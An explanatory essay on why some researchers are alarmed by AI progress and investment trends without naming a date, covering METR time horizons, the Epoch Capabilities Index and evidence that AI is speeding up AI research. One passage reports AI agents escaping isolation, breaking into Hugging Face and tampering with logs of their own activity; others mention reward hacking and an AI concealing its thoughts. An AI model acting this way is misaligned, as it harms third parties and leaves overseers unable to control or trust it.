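# Why Some AI Researchers Are Alarmed by Trends in Breakthroughs and Investment Without Naming a Date

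## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Since about 2012, AI systems have learned to play Go better than any human, write working software and reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the companies that build them have spent more and more on the next generation. Some AI researchers are alarmed by these trends. They expect them to lead to machines more capable than people and think the result could be catastrophic, but they decline to say when it will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, set out this position in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "There are easy calls and hard calls," they write, and they don't attempt the hard call of naming the exact year in which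 dangerous AI will exist. They see a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to respond, so they want people to act "from a position of uncertainty".

The argument from trend is that the direction and pace of AI progress and investment justify alarm, regardless of what any one system can do or when advanced AI arrives.

Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by doing most office work at an ordinary human standard, but most of the researchers who raise the alarm worry chiefly about superintelligence. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive, given as a date or a probability distribution. People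 who seem to disagree about a date often have different milestones in mind. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running AI models. Developers turn money into capability by buying compute in the form of chips, data centres and electricity. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can use to compare this year's models with last year's.

### The premises

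1. AI has repeatedly advanced past limits that people thought firm. This depends on which measures of AI capability are rising, and on how past readings of the trend turned out.
2. The inputs to progress, above all money and compute, are growing fast. Here the questions are what the money invested in AI shows, and whether AI now speeds up its own development and so counts as an input itself.
3. Nothing that anyone knows of guarantees a stop short of transformative AI. The test is whether rising curves show that transformative AI is near.
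4. Such AI could do irreversible harm, and protection takes time to build. How much time decides whether alarm makes sense without a date.
5. So alarm makes sense now, with or without a date. Even if the rest holds, critics ask whether anything could prove the argument wrong and whether the alarm is a product of hype.

The claim about broken limits draws on past surprises. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recall in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. Those of early 2023 wrote fluently but did little better than random guessing on science questions that demand reasoning, and two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates. Forecasters mostly underestimated the pace. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, where the estimated date of the first "truly general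 AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year. It is harder to tell how often forecasters overestimated progress, because a list of broken limits leaves out the ones that held.

Investment is part of the argument because models have improved as compute has increased. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the think tank CFG, cites accelerating technical progress, sustained investment from traditionally conservative companies and shortened expert timelines, and concludes that transformative effects could come within years rather than decades. The timelines add less evidence than they seem to, because experts shorten them partly in response to the same progress and spending.

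The argument needs only the claim that nothing guarantees progress will stop, which is weaker than a prediction that it will continue. In *The Problem*, a long statement of MIRI's case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) add a reason to doubt that human ability is a natural ceiling. They note that within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is evidence against a ceiling at human level, but poor evidence about the speed of progress elsewhere. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself without limit, while much important work has neither.

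A steep trend, such as the fall in battery prices, is not alarming in itself. The argument also needs a separate case that very capable AI could do irreversible damage, and it then weighs the probability of that damage against what is at stake. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who does not know how worried he ought to be, gives the arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*: if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 times a world population of over eight billion). Such arithmetic alone could justify alarm about almost anything if the stakes were large enough, so the argument uses trends to support its estimate of the probability. Rapid progress, heavy spending and the lack of any known barrier are reasons to put the chance well above zero.

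### Two arguments it resembles

Alarm about a particular existing system is different from alarm about a trend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave hacking tests to roughly 1,200 internal AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Better containment or withdrawal of the model might resolve alarm about those agents, but the argument from trend would hold even if every system now in use were harmless.

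The argument is also not a forecast that transformative AI will arrive by a given year. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) does report such a forecast. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That forecast can be checked once the year has passed, but the argument from trend sets no date for checking it, which is why critics call it unfalsifiable.

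*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) offers some evidence that people can share alarm about AI without agreeing on dates. In this conversation, hosted by Patel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, a burst of AI-driven progress will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both think civilisation needs a plan that makes sense. But a one-in-five chance within little more than two years is still a short timeline by most people's standards, and someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might not agree with them.

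### Who holds it, and on what grounds

The people who make the argument rely on the trend to very different degrees. The warning that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026 relies on it most. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned weeks earlier over the rush to self-improving superintelligence. The warning's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

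The argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less. Much of the evidence consists of measurements that have risen over time. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own, with only high-level human supervision. By August, it did 26%. The testing organisation METR measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, judged by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate holds, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take a human expert several months.

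That date depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate. At the faster rate, task length would double seven times between September 2026 and June 2028, making tasks 128 times longer. At the older rate, the same growth would take until late 2030. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, and their recommendations do not depend on the year.

Chan and colleagues also model what happens once AI does all the research. Better software then acts as a larger research workforce, which produces still better software, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects is measured by *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. They take central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill on three subfields of AI. At the average of the underlying figures, each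 doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But for two of the three subfields the 90% range extends below 1, so progress might slow instead, and the calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data. They add that tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months or more, could also slow progress.

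Here too, the trend alone does not show that harm will follow, so the authors argue for that separately. They say that people who take less part in AI research will lose the opportunity and the expertise to catch its faults, and that protection can lag behind threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of vaccine. Legal and physical safeguards can also take years to establish, and the authors warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." They therefore call for preparation before the evidence is complete.

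Clark had made a more personal case a year earlier in "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a speech he printed in issue 431 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). A former technology journalist, he recounts how a system that used more data and compute than its rivals won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. He also describes how compute let the AlphaGo program play the equivalent of thousands of years of Go, and how OpenAI, where he worked at the time, kept enlarging its language models and getting better ones. After a decade of this, he writes, "I do not see technical blockers in front of us." He adds that the leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on AI training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next.

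Clark's speech relies almost entirely on the trend to establish how far AI will go, and he treats that as a reason for optimism. His fear has other sources. Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was a tool. AI had begun to write parts of the code for its successors. He also remembers a boat-racing program at OpenAI in 2016 that never finished the race because it scored more points by circling, crashing and setting itself on fire. Clark acknowledges that the laboratories are betting their own money on the trend. Their spending shows how firmly they believe in it, but is weak evidence that they are right.

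Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is alarmed by the skills AI companies are training for, but he is unsure when superintelligence will arrive. In his TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, expects human actions over the next "two to 10 years" to settle the outcome, and calls for a pause now. According to a news summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), he names four skills that would be enough for an AI to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He considers these very close to what AI companies train for on purpose. In an interview with Tom Reed, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), he expected superintelligence in roughly two to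 three years but readily allowed that it might take 10 to 20.

The argument is mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. All the evidence that current methods work comes from models that remain below human level in important respects, and Irving expects a "phase shift" once models surpass the people who supervise them. A critic might ask why capability should keep following its trend past that point when good behaviour may not. Irving answers partly by comparing the consequences of failure. Developers who train a weak model notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a careful analysis would put the right time to slow down in the past.

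Irving says his 50% figure is not precise and offers it as a sign that fundamental debates remain open. But open debates do not by themselves justify 50%, and someone just as unsure could say 5%. The case for acting without a date is stronger if it also holds at 5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the point about dates most plainly, and their argument depends least on the trend. Both co-authored the statement by Bensinger and colleagues, which has five key points. Only one, that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities, concerns how far AI will go. The others are that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, that building such a system would be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. All five would still hold if AI progress slowed to half its speed tomorrow, so the trend adds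 little to them except urgency.

They do have a loose timeline. In the same statement, they decline to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and write that they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to narrow this to a year. They defend that choice by comparison with Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939 without predicting when they would be built.

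### Who disagrees

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is among those who separate AI safety from AI doom and reject the latter. Others see the alarm as a story that benefits the people telling it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story, and O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, is among those inside the field who think the public has latched onto the field's most extreme views because "fear sells". Krasodomski (2026), of the think tank Chatham House, takes the warnings seriously in *Is AI really getting out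 of control?* but opposes using them as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Some researchers, including Erdil, accept that AI is advancing fast but expect full automation to take considerably longer than the steepest curves suggest.

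## Which measures of AI capability are rising?

People who argue from the trend often begin with a list of breakthroughs. The early entries are the ImageNet image-recognition contest of 2012 and AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. The list continues with OpenAI's language models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and the Olympiad gold of July 2025. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

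Such a list is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a series of measurements because it leaves out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the 372 on which it made progress were roughly one in eleven. The list would look the same if the model had tried 40,000. The list also has no common scale. Nobody can say whether the step from recognising photographs to playing Go was larger than the step from Go to Olympiad problems, so the list can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. To find that out, researchers have to give old and new models the same tasks and count the failures as well as the successes.

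### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series of this kind is METR's record of time horizons. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) restate it formally and add some details in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR starts with a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks take a person from seconds to about 30 hours.

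METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each one. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For example, if two engineers need one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses substitutes such as an expert's estimate.

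Next, the AI attempts the same tasks, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR has it make six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve that links the AI's chance of success to the human time:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task, t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. A more capable AI has a higher a. Each time t doubles, the log of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), drops by b. At p = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so t = 2^(a/b), which is the 50% time horizon.

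If a = 4 and b = 0.5, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For 80% reliability, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (4 − 1.39)/0.5 ≈ 5.2 and t is about 37 minutes. For 99% reliability, the same curve gives less than half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could swing the result.

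The practical meaning of a horizon depends heavily on the success threshold. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the argument that 50% success is transformative for a researcher who checks the output and keeps what works, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer, where the success rate needs to be between 95% and 99.9%. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) lists the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

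The choice of threshold matters less for how fast the horizons grow. In the formula, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on b, so if b stays the same across models, both horizons grow at the same rate. METR reports that the two trends have been very similar, but they may not stay that way. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 and a half hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, a ratio of roughly 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.

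The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended. When AIs succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than the humans they are compared with. Those humans start each task without already knowing the project, as a new hire or freelance contractor would. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

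A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. This suggests that the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI.

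### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR's original series began with GPT-2 in 2019, at about two seconds. The table lists some of the leading models since GPT-4. Its figures for the two Claude Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
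| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra does not take the central figure literally. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is best read as a minimum.

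The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's first paper, in March 2025. Later estimates are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites a doubling every four months, and the warning by Chan and colleagues used three months for the period since 2024.

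These figures differ partly because they cover different periods. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 240-fold in about 37 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, it grew sevenfold in eight months, or one doubling in just under three months. The second calculation uses only two models, one of them at the unreliable end of the scale, so it is weak evidence that the pace has increased again. But the difference between the published rates is large. Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year, compared with 8-fold for a doubling time of four months and 16-fold for three.

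The overall rise does not seem to depend on one particular set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and different testing software, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The 19 models it did not re-estimate included some that were no longer available, early ones such as GPT-2 that would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling software, and others too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

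METR also compared how well different curves fitted the trend for models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejected a sigmoid because it saw no sign of slowing, although the early part of a sigmoid looks much like an exponential.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

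Their baseline was a version of the formula that Alexander Barry had tried in work for METR. This version uses the same value of b for all AIs and lets only a differ. They then built two more flexible models.

The simpler one replaces log₂(t) with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b f(log₂(t))

The spline f can bend but never decreases, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. All 26 AIs share the same f, so it converts human minutes into difficulty for AIs. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate spline to each AI, but that did not beat the baseline.

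The other model comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. It estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a question counts as hard if able candidates get it wrong, whatever the examiner expected. Nguyen and Fithian treat the AIs as candidates and METR's tasks as questions. A task's difficulty is the sum of f(log₂(t)), an effect shared by related tasks, and a remainder specific to that task. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, which METR's formula does not allow.

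This model also accounts for similarity between repeated runs. The baseline assumes that runs are independent, but then an AI's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, and in the data this happens in 83%. Six runs that all end the same way carry less information than six independent ones, so the model gives them less weight.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted results for every family. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

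The fitted spline is nearly straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. For some models of the GPT-4 era, the new estimates fall outside METR's own 95% intervals.

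This is a reason to distrust comparisons between particular models in that stretch, but it does little to undermine the overall trend. For the strongest AIs, the baseline and both new models nearly agree, so the flat stretch cannot account for the growth from GPT-5 onwards. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential rise, writing that "we do not challenge it here". Their statistical models don't use release dates, so the rise comes from the data and not from the modelling. They also assume that the tasks represent real software work and that METR timed the humans accurately, so their acceptance of the trend doesn't settle either question.

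Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model gives each AI an ability score that can be calculated without using human completion times. As a side result, they found that these scores, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of task length in human hours. The match also means that a linear rise in the ability score becomes exponential when converted to human time. People who say AI is improving exponentially and people who say it is improving steadily could therefore be describing the same data in different units.

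A separate check, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, looked at the human timings. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even where it rests on a few attempts or on an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

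- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

The growth rate is more robust than the level because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratio between two models does not change. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

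### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's method is expensive and covers few kinds of work. Most other measures of AI are benchmarks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to 100% and their scores no longer distinguish them. They also cite documented cases of contamination, where test questions turn up in a model's training data. Language models largely drafted the text of this RAND report under human direction.

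Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, deal with saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It is a capability index, meaning a single score that combines many benchmarks. Like Nguyen and Fithian's second model, it rests on item-response theory. Each AI gets a capability score C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how sharply it separates weaker AIs from stronger ones. The expected result is then

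score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

An AI whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 1, an AI one unit stronger should score 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. But an AI four units above the difficulty should score 98.2% and one five units above it 99.3%, so the same one-unit improvement adds only about one point. Scores are also compressed near zero, where a bad model and a much worse one both score about zero. The formula corrects for this compression at both ends.

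It also lets researchers compare AIs that never took the same test. Suppose a 2023 model took only an easy benchmark, a 2026 model took only a hard one, and several models from the years between took both. The scores of the models that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is, so researchers can place the 2023 and 2026 models on one scale.

The ECI differs from the time horizon mainly in its unit. METR's scale is based on the working time of a human engineer, so it needs tasks that people have been timed completing. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI is not tied to any such measure outside AI. It can therefore include many more benchmarks, but it is harder to interpret. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but the ECI's zero point and unit size are set by convention, so doubling the score does not mean doubling the capability.

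The two measures are also less independent than they look, since both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers train recent models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the ones that work. This is easiest in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that progress on skills that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much. It found no comparable acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, where models worked without external tools, a setup that this training had not focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of data from before the new training methods, which was too little to rule out a change.

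### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes, and very few of these are left for the strongest models. Cotra described METR's task set as nearly saturated as early as March 2026. It has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR more often has to guess the human time for the long ones. This makes the estimates much less precise. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12, which is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. A trend fitted to many models is more precise than any one point on it, but detecting a recent change of pace depends on the latest points.

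By June 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to set an upper bound on the abilities of the best models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's tests. METR judged the results consistent with an advance roughly on trend, based partly on information that Anthropic had shared. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On one open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

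Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and costly to prepare. If four engineers each attempt a 30-hour task, METR has to pay for up to 120 hours of skilled work to place one point on the scale, and some of the engineers may fail. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising in step with human time beyond the present range. It could level off again at 50 hours, or rise steeply.

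METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

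These results fit the pattern that Epoch AI warned about. They show that a 16-hour horizon on software tasks does not mean a 16-hour horizon on everything. A single round of tests can't show how quickly judgment is improving, and it may be improving just as fast from a lower starting point. METR found something similar in other fields, where horizons also grew exponentially but differed greatly in length.

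Measurements inside AI companies could fill part of the gap, but outsiders can check little of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of the internal data companies have published point to much shorter horizons on real work than the benchmark trend implies.

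### A Keeling curve for AI?

The time-horizon chart has become a public symbol as well as a research result. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls it a Rorschach test because optimists take it as proof that machines will soon match skilled people at most work, while others see a warning of catastrophe. However, the chart measures only programming and AI research tasks.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt proposed a more precise comparison in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026), which Nguyen and Fithian discuss. He likened the time-horizon chart to the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. That curve showed that concentrations were rising fast and helped guide climate strategy worldwide. Steinhardt suggested that the time-horizon chart could do the same for AI risk, and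 to some extent it already has. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to spur calls for a slowdown, including from Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026.

The time-horizon chart resembles the Keeling curve in one respect that matters to the argument from trend, which is that it shows a direction and a pace without predicting an event. People could see from the Keeling curve that carbon dioxide was rising without knowing the year of any particular climate disaster.

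The comparison fails because the two curves measure different kinds of things. Carbon dioxide concentration is a physical quantity, and two accurate instruments sampling the same air will agree on it. A time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, is a statistical estimate. It depends on the tasks METR chose, the engineers it hired and the formula it fitted, and a different set of tasks could give the same model a very different horizon. Developers can also train their models on tasks like those in the test, whereas measuring carbon dioxide does not change its concentration. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable readings at about 16 hours, while Keeling's instruments kept working as concentrations rose. Climate scientists also had a physical theory of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but there is no comparable theory of what happens to the world when an AI's time horizon reaches a month.

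## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

If an AI could complete month-long tasks, its developer would probably use it first to help develop its successor. Most of the growth on METR's chart came from research that people did. If AI now does enough of that research to speed it up, growth will be faster than before, and forecasters who extend the past trend will expect each milestone too late.

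Faster progress also means less warning. Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the old pace. At twice that pace it would arrive in two years, or in 18 months if the pace doubled again after the first year. A safeguard that takes three years to build would be ready in time only at the old pace.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a fully autonomous system that designs and develops its own successor, and says that "we are not there yet" and may never get there. The dispute in late 2026 is about an earlier stage, in which people still direct the research and AI speeds up their work.

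### Why usage figures don't settle it

AI companies publish many figures about their own use of AI. Anthropic, for example, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't mean that research goes eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of research, and when it takes less effort, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth the time before. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies that AI more than doubles the speed at which individual researchers work, an "uplift" above 2.

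The share of work that AI does is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues gave a figure of 26% for Anthropic in August 2026. If AI did that part of the research instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the true speedup may be higher, but the share alone isn't enough to calculate it.

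*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The Rundown AI notes that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. They also had more compute, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate.

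These figures describe activity inside the companies. The argument from trend depends on whether the resulting models are improving faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR assessed whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the reviewers saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

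The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

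Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both say the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, describes it as the previous twelve months. The difference matters because the acceleration that Epoch AI found seems to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A baseline that starts in March 2024 includes some slower months from before that change, which could make the latest year look faster. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

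Other choices also change the estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores could hide part of a real acceleration. Data from unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

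METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it 1.8-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's account therefore implies that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people.

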